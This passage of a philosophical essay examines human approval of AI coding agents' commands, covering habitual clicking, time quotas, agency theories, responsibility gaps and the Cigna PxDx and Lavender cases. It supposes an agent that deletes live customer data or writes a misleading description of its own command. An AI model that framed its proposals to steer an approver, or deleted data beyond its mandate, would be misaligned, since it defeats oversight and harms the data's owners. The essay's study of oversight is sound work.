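Suppose the approver's employer requires her to answer two hundred prompts an hour, which leaves eighteen seconds for each. She would refuse a bad command if she had time to find the fault, but she knows she doesn't have time. She has decided to keep up the pace instead of protesting, slowing down or leaving, and how free that decision is depends on what she would lose by choosing one of the alternatives.

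Lusson's concept fits this situation better than it fits the coding agent. The manager demands the pace, knows that the staff will probably meet it, and may well foresee that they will do it by approving commands unread. To explain why Maya didn't read one of those commands, we have to mention the manager's purposes as well as hers. But the manager hasn't demanded that she delete any particular data.

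Whether deference is warranted depends on evidence that the agent is reliable. Suppose the agent has cleared the same test folder four hundred times, and colleagues have checked every deletion and found no mistakes. Owens points out that someone who habitually follows a wise parent's advice does what there is good reason to do without knowing the reasons. Maya can follow the agent in the same way. She relies on its judgement that these files can go, but she has judged for herself that the agent is reliable at this job, and she can defend that judgement.

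If the four hundred deletions are a fair sample, the agent's true error rate could be as high as about 0.75%, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for test data that anyone can recreate, but not for customer records. The deletions were also all in one folder, so they are little evidence about a command that names the live database. Maya has to read at least enough of each command to see what kind it is, so that she approves only what she has reason to trust.

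An indifferent approver has time to read the command and no special reason to trust the agent, but doesn't care what it deletes. If Maya is indifferent, she may intend something as broad as the agent doing whatever it was about to do. Her click expresses no judgement about this command. But if Smith is right that what people fail to notice generally reflects what they take to matter, her click may reveal more about her than one made from habit or under a quota, because it shows how little she cares about the company's data.

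The table compares the four with considered approval.

| Kind of approval | What Maya intends | Would she have refused a bad proposal? | Whose judgement the deletion expresses | Where her own decision lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered approval | To clear the old test data | Yes, if she could see the fault | Hers, including the agent's choices that she saw and agreed with | In this approval |
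| Habituated clicking | To get past the prompt | Rarely | The agent's | In her early approvals and in letting the habit continue |
| Clicking forced by quotas or time limits | To keep up the pace | Only if the fault was obvious at a glance | The agent's about the data, her employer's about speed | In accepting the pace, as far as she had a choice |
| Warranted deference | To let a reliable system do a familiar job | Only if it was visibly a different kind of job | The agent's about the data, hers about its reliability | In deciding to trust it with such jobs |
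| Indifference | To let the agent do whatever it proposes | No | The agent's, though her click shows what she cares about | In not bothering to look |

In every row, deleting the data counts as Maya's act under Davidson's test, as long as the agent runs the command she clicked on. The rows differ in how much of the deletion she intended and how much of the judgement behind it was hers.

One kind of approval can also turn into another without the approver noticing. Maya might start trusting the agent in January on good evidence and still be clicking "approve" in June, after the developer has replaced the model behind it. Many participants in the heart-sound experiment similarly kept deferring to the AI.

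We can sometimes tell the kinds of rubber-stamping apart by changing the approver's situation. If Maya starts reading when her manager drops the quota, lack of time was probably the cause. If she starts reading when she hears that the agent's new version deleted a colleague's files, she was probably relying on evidence that the agent was safe. If neither makes a difference, she was probably clicking out of habit or indifference.

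## Is the outcome the AI system's action, or a joint one?

When Maya clicks to approve without reading, the judgement that the data can be deleted is the coding agent's, if it is anyone's. It may be no one's, because a machine can produce a result without judging or deciding anything, as a calculator or a shredder does. The deletion can be the coding agent's action, or a joint action with Maya, only if the coding agent is capable of acting at all. Wong (2025) observes that writers on artificial agents usually assume that such agents can act and don't ask how this is possible.

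### What it takes to be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed a general test in *Group Agency* (2011). Something is an agent if it meets three conditions:

1. It has states that represent how things are in its environment.
2. It has states that specify how it requires things to be, which are its goals.
3. It can process these states so as to intervene when its environment doesn't match its goals.

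Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) applies the test to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program passes because it represents the board position, aims to win, and chooses moves that tend to lead to a win.

Maya's coding agent seems to pass as well. It lists a folder's contents and records which files are there and how old they are. Its goal is a system without old test data. If the files are still there, it writes a command to remove them, and if the command fails, it reads the error message and tries another. The approval gate limits only the third condition, since the agent can't delete anything until Maya says yes. An accountant who can't pay a bill without a signature is similarly limited but is still an agent.

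The conditions are easy to meet, and even a robot vacuum cleaner might meet them. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that some systems with limited capacities are better seen as "advanced tools". List's reason for treating something as an agent is that we can't explain its behaviour otherwise. For example, economists explain what a firm does by its pursuit of profit, and their success gives us a provisional reason to think that the firm really has that goal. The same reasoning applies to software. If Maya asks why the coding agent proposed deleting a folder, it helps her to hear that the agent took the folder for old test data and was trying to clear such data, whereas a list of the billions of calculations behind the command would not help.

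List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, adds a test of whether such states control what a system does. A state passes if the system would not have acted as it did without the state, and would have acted the same way with it in other similar circumstances. An engineer could try this on the coding agent by renaming the test folder "customer orders" and giving its old name to another folder. If the agent now proposes deleting the other folder, its proposals depend on what it takes a folder to contain.

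A sceptic can reply that the coding agent is still only a mechanism. List answers that a person is also a mechanism at the level of cells, and that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false.

### The case for calling it a tool

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents in the sense that moral responsibility requires. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's output gets its meaning from people in the same way.

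A model produces text by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The system then selects one, often with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different commands. Keshet argues that this isn't choosing, because the system doesn't commit itself to any of the options or regard the result as its own. The same applies to models that write out their reasoning first, since they produce each step in the same way.

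Randomness is not choice, but the case for agency doesn't rely on randomness. The rest of the argument depends partly on how models learn. Keshet describes training in which a model learns to predict the next word of human text, and infers that it picks up statistical patterns rather than meanings. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a further phase, in which people or other AI systems rate a model's responses and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Keshet also objects that models trained on text have no contact with the things their words refer to. A coding agent has at least some contact, because it can run a command and check whether the files are still there.

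Learning to predict text can also give a model representations of things other than text. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained separate programs to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. These programs were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

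Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, which supports List and Pettit's first condition. They are less sure that models have goals. The way models play games suggests planning, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the evidence settles whether models have stable dispositions to act.

Other recent work is divided. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of theories, language agents can have beliefs and desires. On one of these theories, believing something means having an internal symbol for it that plays the right part in causing behaviour. A language agent stores its plans as English sentences and acts on them, so the sentences could be such symbols. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency that people attribute to them.

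According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers have no established method for attributing goals to such agents. In the paper's experiment, a language-model agent navigated a grid to reach a target. Its performance varied with the grid's difficulty but held up when the experimenters changed the grid without making it harder. We would expect this if the agent was heading for the target and not just repeating familiar routes.

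Some of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, contrasts accounts on which having goals means showing a certain pattern of behaviour with accounts that require real internal representations. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) is closer to the behavioural accounts. It describes AI systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals. A coding agent that responds to error messages does this to a considerable extent.

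In this modest sense, the coding agent acts, much as a sheepdog does. It can still be a tool, because farmers use sheepdogs. It remains unclear whether Maya works with the coding agent or only uses it.

### Partner or instrument?

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that people and automated systems work together. An automated car pursues a goal and follows traffic rules under the authority of people who can stop it or take over. On his view, such systems have supervised agency but lack responsible agency, which involves understanding criticism of one's actions and being able to defend or change them. A present-day coding agent can at least produce a defence of its actions when asked, though the defence may not show why it acted.

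Supervised agents don't always collaborate with their supervisors. In Nyholm's example, a child who decides to play with some toys while a parent watches is acting alone. If the parent asks the child to rake leaves and watches to see that the job goes well, they are collaborating, even though the child does most of the work. Whether they are collaborating depends on who started the activity and whose goal it serves. Self-driving cars don't choose their own destinations, so Nyholm regards them as collaborators.

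The human is normally the responsible partner. Nyholm imagines an adult who gets a child to help rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but we hold the adult responsible, because the adult starts the robbery, supervises it and is a fully responsible agent.

An approval gate complicates this because Maya started the task but the coding agent initiated the proposal. By Nyholm's standard, her request probably decides the matter, since the proposal serves her goal of clearing old test data. If the agent proposed installing a game unrelated to any task, it would be more like a child asking permission to play, and permission wouldn't make the game a joint project.

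Even when the coding agent is doing what Maya asked, she may not be supervising it in Nyholm's sense. The driver in one of the paper's examples watches the car and would take over if necessary. An approver who rubber-stamps proposals has the power to stop the coding agent but wouldn't use it.

Köhler accepts that AI systems have supervised agency but denies that this makes them collaborators. Similarly, two strangers who happen to walk next to each other are not going for a walk together, even if one is watching the other closely.

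The strangers lack a shared intention. On Michael Bratman's account, which Köhler considers the best available to Nyholm, two people share an intention to go for a walk if each intends that they walk, each intends this to happen because of both intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. Scott Shapiro extended the account to superiors and subordinates, whose plans fit together because the subordinate adopts the superior's orders. Other accounts make it harder for AI systems to qualify. Margaret Gilbert requires the partners to have obligations to each other, and John Searle treats shared intention as a basic feature of biological creatures.

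Köhler argues that supervision isn't enough for acting together. An automated car may aim to reach an address while its passenger aims to use it to get home, and the car can do its job without either intending that they make the journey together.

Approval adds an exchange that the car journey lacks, since the coding agent asks Maya before acting and changes its plan if she says no. But a word processor also displays a confirmation prompt before replacing a file, and we don't usually think of that as a joint action with its user. Maya's case would look more like joint action if she and the coding agent had spent an hour discussing which data to keep, each revising the plan in response to the other. Köhler leaves open whether an AI system could meet Bratman's conditions, but one that can discuss a plan comes closer than a car does.

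It would still fall short in many cases. If the description on Maya's screen is false, the plan isn't common knowledge. If she approves without reading, she has no plan for this particular deletion, so the coding agent's plan has nothing to fit with. Even a considered approval reverses Shapiro's arrangement, because the subordinate drafts the plan and the person in authority adopts it.

Köhler proposes instead that people use AI systems as instruments, as they use horses for travel and dogs for finding drugs. These animals are minimal agents, which can act but can't be morally responsible. Using one brings familiar duties of care, such as making sure a police dog has enough training and won't attack bystanders. Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog and using an unreliable machine if each has a 5% chance of harming a bystander.

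This comparison suits approval well. Some gundogs find a bird, stop, and drive it into the air only when the hunter gives a command. The dog acts first by finding the bird, but the hunter is still using the dog. Similarly, the coding agent doesn't become Maya's partner just because it made the proposal. But a hunter can usually look at what the dog has found, while Maya may have only the coding agent's account of what it found.

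### Who writes the description?

The coding agent usually writes both the command and the sentence explaining it to Maya. People intend their actions under some descriptions and not others, so whoever writes the description helps determine what the approver can intend.

Suppose the test folder also supplies sample products to the company's online shop. The coding agent could describe the same command as "clear old test data", "delete 4,000 files" or "delete the files behind the shop's sample products". All three descriptions would be true, and if Maya clicked, the same files would disappear whichever one she had read. She would approve the first intending to tidy up, but she would probably refuse the last, or at least ask a question.

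Officials who draft a referendum question have a similar power. Voters decide the result, but they can only answer the question they are given. But opposing campaigns have weeks to tell voters what the question leaves out. At an approval gate, Maya may see only one description, written by the system whose proposal is under review.

Perhaps nobody has told Maya anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, Maya is like someone reading a gauge, and a false description would be a fault rather than a lie.

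This would affect whether the coding agent can deceive her, but it would make little difference to what she intends. She reads "clear old test data" as ordinary English and forms her intention accordingly, whether or not the coding agent meant anything by those words.

Maya can avoid relying on the coding agent's description by reading the command herself, if she knows how. Someone who can't read code needs another source, such as a separate program that lists the files a command would affect. The approver would then no longer depend only on the agent's description.

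### What a yes does to the chain

Under Hart and Honoré's principle, a free, informed and deliberate approval breaks the causal link between the proposal and the outcome. But the coding agent both proposes the command and runs it after Maya clicks to approve it.

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing a loan, an officer considers the case and agrees, and an ordinary program sends the letter. The officer's decision makes the AI system an adviser. Maya's coding agent is more like a consultant who recommends shredding a file and then shreds it, because her approval doesn't change the fact that the agent carried out the deletion. Her approval also separates the agent from the outcome only as far as she understood what would be deleted, so it doesn't cover a customer's order that she didn't know was among the test data.

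A predictable approval does not by itself make the outcome the AI system's action alone, because people often give predictable answers for good reasons. If the coding agent proposes something plainly sensible, anyone could predict that a careful approver would agree, but her decision would be no less free or informed. In Blomberg's example, Stringer could predict that Omar would probably take revenge, but Omar still killed Mouzone freely.

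A rubber-stamped yes leaves the chain of causation intact because it is uninformed, not because it is predictable. But unlike Stringer, a coding agent can propose a harmful action without aiming at the harm.

Suppose Maya rubber-stamps every command. If the coding agent had picked a different folder, that folder would have been deleted, but if Maya had held different views about which folders were worth keeping, the result would have been the same. By List's test of control, then, the coding agent controls what the command deletes, while Maya controls only whether it runs, since nothing happens until she approves it. If she reads each command and decides on its merits, what gets deleted depends on her views as well as on the coding agent's choice.

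### Two ways for "both" to be true

Saying that Maya and the coding agent both deleted the data could mean that each performed a separate act and both acts led to the same result. A landlord and a bailiff can both evict a tenant in this way, the landlord by giving the order and the bailiff by changing the locks. It could also mean that Maya and the agent performed one act together, as two people do when they carry a piano downstairs.

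Maya and the coding agent can perform two acts with one result without sharing an intention. She deleted the data by approving the command, and the coding agent deleted it by running the command. This can be true even if she never read the command or the description misled her. The coding agent only has to be an agent in List and Pettit's modest sense. If it isn't, Maya is the only agent, and the coding agent is a complicated mechanism.

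Carrying a piano together is different because each person does their part as a contribution to something they are doing together. When Maya approves a one-line request, we usually have little reason to think that she and the coding agent are acting together in this way. A long discussion of what to delete makes it more plausible that they are, provided that the coding agent can have the intentions Bratman requires.

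If the landlord and the bailiff each evicted the tenant, the landlord didn't do half an eviction. Likewise, the deletion is no less Maya's act because the coding agent ran the command. Agency in such cases isn't a fixed quantity, so the person doesn't lose whatever the machine gains.

Acting together also doesn't create a new agent. List points out that striking workers, or villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need, remain individual agents even though they act jointly. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), a group agent must pursue shared goals flexibly across varied situations and be able to make and honour commitments. Maya and her coding agent don't become a group agent by working together for an afternoon. Her company might be one, and it can act through both of them.

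In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) use the term "co-agency" for responsible action that people and machines produce jointly. Their example is a boy with compulsive handwashing whose therapists offer him a wristband that signals when his stress is rising. The treatment depends on the boy, his parents, the therapists, the technicians and the sensors, and none of the people fully understands or controls the arrangement. They conclude that responsibility arises within such networks and can't be attributed to separate actors, human or digital.

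Their approach helps explain why a deletion happened. Maya's employer set her pace, a developer designed the prompt, and someone decided which commands would need approval. But if the action belongs only to the network, it is hard to say what changes when Maya starts reading the commands. The network may have the same members and produce the same result, but she now intends more of that result and contributes more of the judgement behind it.

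### Can the AI system be to blame?

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, imagine a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a dark, narrow lane and runs him over because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. We would call the driver ruthless. They also imagine a self-driving taxi that does the same thing for the same goal, and argue that it is blameworthy too.

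They mean blameworthy in the attributability sense, in which it is fitting to judge an agent negatively and disapprove of what it did. On the theory they adopt, an agent deserves this kind of blame if it acted as it did because it lacked a desire for something good, such as avoiding killing people. The taxi has no such desire. Its designers could easily have given it one, and it would then have stopped.

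Hakli and Mäkelä reject this kind of conclusion because engineers give robots their goals, which makes robots like manipulated people. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a ruthless person is ruthless whatever made them so, although their history may make it unfair to punish them. Keshet raises the more basic objection that if a system has no commitments of its own, its conduct can't express ruthlessness, and responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use it.

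The taxi is an easier case than a real coding agent because the example stipulates that the taxi has one clear goal. The argument would support calling the coding agent careless if it deleted customer records because it gave no weight to the customers' interests, and would have checked the database if it had given them weight. To show this, an investigator would have to establish the agent's goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein's caution suggests that would be difficult.

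## Who is to blame when an approved action does harm?

Even if the coding agent was careless with the customer records, it can't apologise to the customers or compensate them. People who want to hold someone accountable will turn to Maya, her employer or the company that built the agent. They can't use Davidson's test to decide which of these to blame, since people can do harm without deserving blame for it.

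### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame only if they had control over what happened and knew enough about what they were doing. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of human oversight, gives a causal version in which people are responsible for a bad outcome only if their actions led to it and they understood the decision well enough.

An approval gate gives Maya at least formal control, because nothing happens until she clicks. But when she clicks within a second, she knows almost nothing about the command. If blame requires knowledge, she seems less blameworthy the less she reads. Few people would accept that conclusion, but it also seems wrong to blame approvers for what they could not have known.

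Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to be effective at reducing the risks of an AI system:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are and how to reduce them.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
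- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

On one account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, so an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

Maya could have a reject button and still lack causal power. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no difference a pseudo-option, such as pressing a broken stop button or rejecting a command in a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. But an unattractive option is still a real one. If the only drawback of rejecting a command is that it would annoy her manager, Maya has the power to reject it.

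She could also lack self-control, in their sense, if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Their example is someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving cars where nothing ever happens. Fifty-nine harmless prompts may have a similar effect. If so, clicking out of habit would be partly a fault in the job.

Sterz and colleagues define the condition of epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge. An approver who could have read the command in ten seconds but didn't bother lacks that knowledge, so their definition, taken literally, implies that she is not responsible for the deletion. We can avoid this result by asking what she was in a position to know.

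### Does an approver need the system's reasons?

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) say in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. This condition excuses the person in the earlier example whose switch set off an unexpected explosion, but not the lazy approver, because she could have read the command on her screen.

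Sometimes, however, the approver can't see from the proposal alone what is wrong with it. Baum and colleagues imagine Herbert, a human resources manager who makes the final decision on job applicants after receiving an AI system's recommendation. The system recommends rejecting April because she is a Black woman, but it doesn't explain why. Herbert has good reason to trust the system because it is accredited. He knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not responsible for the discrimination.

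The system might have relied on April's university, hobbies and postcode instead of using her race directly. If an explanation showed Herbert this, he might recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood. He still might not be sure that the system was biased, but he would have reason to check how it ranked similar candidates.

Baum and colleagues also consider what happens if Herbert disagrees with the system. He has read the applications and put April in his top three, but the system left her out of its own. It may be biased, or it may be relying on evidence that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her.

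They conclude that a recommendation without reasons is often useless or worse. If it matches what Herbert already thinks, it adds nothing, and if it doesn't, he can't resolve the disagreement responsibly. This underrates agreement, since an independent second opinion can justify more confidence. They concede that Herbert could sometimes justifiably defer to the system because of its track record. But his own record may be just as good, and it is hard to measure whether a company has hired the best applicant.

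The argument applies better to Herbert than to Maya. Discrimination depends on the reasons for a decision, so Herbert can't detect it from the recommendation alone. The damage in Maya's case depends on what the command does, which she can check by reading the command and looking up the database. She would need the agent's reasons only to judge something like the ninety-day cut-off.

Baum and colleagues also require an explanation to give information that the system actually used, not a story made up afterwards. The rationales in the Harvard experiment may not have met this requirement. A plausible but invented rationale would make Herbert look responsible without telling him why the system had rejected April.

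### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. If an ordinary machine goes wrong, we can usually blame the manufacturer for a defect or the operator for misusing it. But a machine that changes its behaviour through experience may do things its manufacturer could not predict and its operator could not control. Matthias concluded that blaming either of them would be unfair. His gap concerns accountability, whereas Zeiser's concerns whose values a decision expresses.

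Baum and colleagues recommend a human in the loop partly to close this gap. They want someone to be accountable because the prospect of blame would make Herbert more careful, and because April deserves an apology. They compare her with the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. It seems unjust for April to be in the same position, because people built and installed the system that harmed her.

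Köhler, writing with Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, replies to Matthias that our ordinary ideas of negligence and recklessness cover most of the supposed gaps. A reckless person knows that they are taking an unjustified risk, and a negligent person fails to notice a risk that they should have noticed. Either can be to blame without intending the harm or knowing exactly how it will happen. For example, we blame a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian even though he couldn't have predicted which one he would hit.

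The disagreement is largely about how much someone must be able to foresee to be responsible for a harm. Baum and colleagues argue that developers and employers often can't foresee a particular harmful output, and so are not responsible for it. But Maya's employer can be responsible without predicting the particular command that deletes the customer records. If Maya gets 500 prompts a week, 1% of them are bad, and she catches bad commands at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about four of them will get past her every week. An employer who knows this and keeps no backup is reckless, and one who never thought about it is probably negligent.

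An approved action can do harm even when nobody was negligent. Baum and colleagues describe a system that is the least biased anyone could build, and better than any human, but still treats a few applicants unfairly. If everyone involved took reasonable care, one can call the unfair treatment an accident, as we do when a well-maintained bridge fails in an unprecedented storm. Baum and colleagues would still want those applicants to have someone to hold responsible, though they accept that having nobody responsible may be tolerable when the stakes are low or there is no time for a person to decide.

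Harm that is nobody's fault is probably rare with coding agents today. Companies can keep backups, restrict an agent's access and plant errors to see whether approvers catch them, and a company that has done none of these has not taken reasonable care.

### Blaming the nearest person

Even when someone is responsible for a harm, people may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

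Baum and colleagues mention a crash that shows how someone who is partly at fault can still take more than a fair share of the blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, was looking away. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors brought no charges against Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company's safety culture.

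An approval gate makes this more likely because it records a named person's approval. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses "trivial monitoring" for a setup in which the person can only let the system proceed or halt it. In "involved interaction", by contrast, the system and the person pass the work back and forth, and each response affects what comes next. Maya is a trivial monitor because she can only click approve or reject. Her interaction with the agent would have been involved if they had worked out together which data to delete.

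Chiodo and colleagues find that the more often a system consults a person, the more that person learns about how it is reaching its result, but the harder it becomes to say who is responsible for that result. When the person gives only a single yes or no, blame is easy to assign, but that person may understand very little. They also sort the failures of human-in-the-loop systems into five groups, only one of which covers failures by the human. The other four cover the machine, the workflow, the interface, and outside pressures such as unreasonable workplace demands.

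Ben Green extends the criticism to rules that require oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency can justify using a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will check its output, and can blame that person when the check fails. Green proposes that agencies first show evidence that their form of oversight works.

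Human checks can be useful even if Green is right. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught a system's errors, and even Anthropic's testers stopped some of the dangerous commands. A weak check does little harm if nobody relies on it, but it shields a company from blame when the company leaves out backups or access limits because an approver is supposed to catch everything.

### Choosing not to look

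Maya may still be to blame for her own part. Philosophers call ignorance culpable if it is the person's own fault. In an example from the philosopher Holly Smith, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen, which damages the baby's eyes. The doctor did not know this was dangerous, but would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. If he is to blame for the damage, it seems to be because he had earlier failed to read that issue.

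Unlike the doctor, who doesn't know he has missed anything, Maya would say, if asked as she clicked, that she hadn't read the command. Approving a command she knows she hasn't read is itself a risk, so we may not need to look for an earlier mistake. If she also realises that the agent sometimes gets things wrong and can reach live data, she is being reckless.

By the sixtieth prompt, approving may be such a habit that Maya no longer notices she isn't reading. In that case, her fault may lie in her earlier approvals, when she could still see the habit forming and did nothing about it.

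Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen think that tracing blame back in this way excuses most people. On their view, we are to blame for acting in ignorance only if we are to blame for the ignorance itself, and we are to blame for that only if it resulted from a wrong we knowingly did earlier. Maya, like the walker whose habit began with a sunny Monday, may never have made a choice that seemed wrong to her at the time. If so, their view implies that she isn't to blame for the deletion.

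Others deny that blame requires knowingly doing wrong. On Angela Smith's view, people can criticise Maya directly for failing to notice what the command would do. This seems right if Maya is indifferent, but less so if she is generally careful and has become used to the prompts. Most people would blame her a little in that case, as they would a driver who misses a road sign on a familiar route.

Time pressure can shift much of the choice from Maya to her employer. Suppose again that she has to answer two hundred prompts an hour, and that a proper check takes a minute. She can check fewer than sixty. By setting the quota, the employer has decided that at least 140 will go unchecked, though Maya still decides which ones. She is more to blame if she skips a command that names the live database than if she skips one of fifty requests to list the contents of a folder.

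The employer bears most of the blame if it knew, or should have known, that the quota left no time for checking, and if Maya could not realistically refuse it. She is even less to blame if she warned her manager. But if the employer set a reasonable pace and gave her the authority to slow down, she could still choose to check.

Employers can punish people for checking. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports on Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for Cigna, a large American health insurer. Day found errors in the cases nurses prepared for her, including the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. Day said her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

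If Day had given in and started signing without checking, she would have known that some of the files were wrong. That knowledge would have made her more to blame than someone who had never found an error, but her employer's threat would still have counted in her favour. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer and the company that deploys the system can both be responsible for the same risk.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

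Cigna also had a faster process, called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023). Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. If a patient's claim paired a test or procedure with an illness it was not listed for, the system flagged the claim for denial. A medical director, a doctor Cigna employed to review claims, then had to sign off on the denial.

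According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit fifty at a time. Former employees said the doctors didn't see the patients' records. The company sent each medical director a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

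Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of the denials. His own doctor had suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previous record of a deficiency. An independent reviewer eventually ruled that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid. The company had estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

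Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, and argues that the doctors could work efficiently because they relied on policies based on medical research.

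Evidence other than the disputed average also suggests that the claims weren't reviewed carefully. ProPublica found that one medical director had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. That may be enough time to check two codes against a list, but not to judge whether a particular patient needed a test.

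Cigna's best defence is that the doctors only needed to compare codes. If the list is medically sound, they were right to trust it, and a longer look would have added little. But this justifies trusting the list only on whether a claim matches the policy. An unusual patient could still have needed the test, and two former Cigna doctors said the flagged claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender.

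So the doctors denied the claims by signing the denials, but whoever wrote the list mostly made the judgement. The doctors are open to some blame, because a doctor knows what a patient will take a signed medical decision to mean. But the company had chosen the method, and no individual doctor could have decided to hire the staff needed for a slower one. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, while at five minutes each they would take 25,000 hours, or the full working time of nearly eighty doctors over the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

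In 2023, patients sued Cigna, not the doctors. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue in March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that Cigna could not reasonably read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

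The court had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, and it has not found that any of this happened. It dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money, and it dismissed the remaining claims of three patients whose cases had not gone through PxDx. The surviving claims were that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms and had violated California's unfair competition law. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

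Two of the six patients named in the complaint remain in the case after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August. The parties proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position, with the last brief on that question due in March 2027. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

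### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that, according to intelligence officers, the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

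The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If that is true, the analysts gave considered approvals and should answer for their own judgements. If the officers' account is true, the officers knew the error rate but knew too little about each target to judge it. Anyone who set the policy knowing that rate accepted in advance that many people on the list would be there by mistake. On that account, both the commanders and the officers were reckless, and the commanders had more power to change the procedure.

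### When a company blames the user

Amazon blamed the outage involving its Kiro coding tool on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. This traces the fault to a choice someone made before the tool deleted anything, which is reasonable. But "user" could mean the engineer working with Kiro, whoever gave that engineer too much access, or whoever decided that nobody needed to check.

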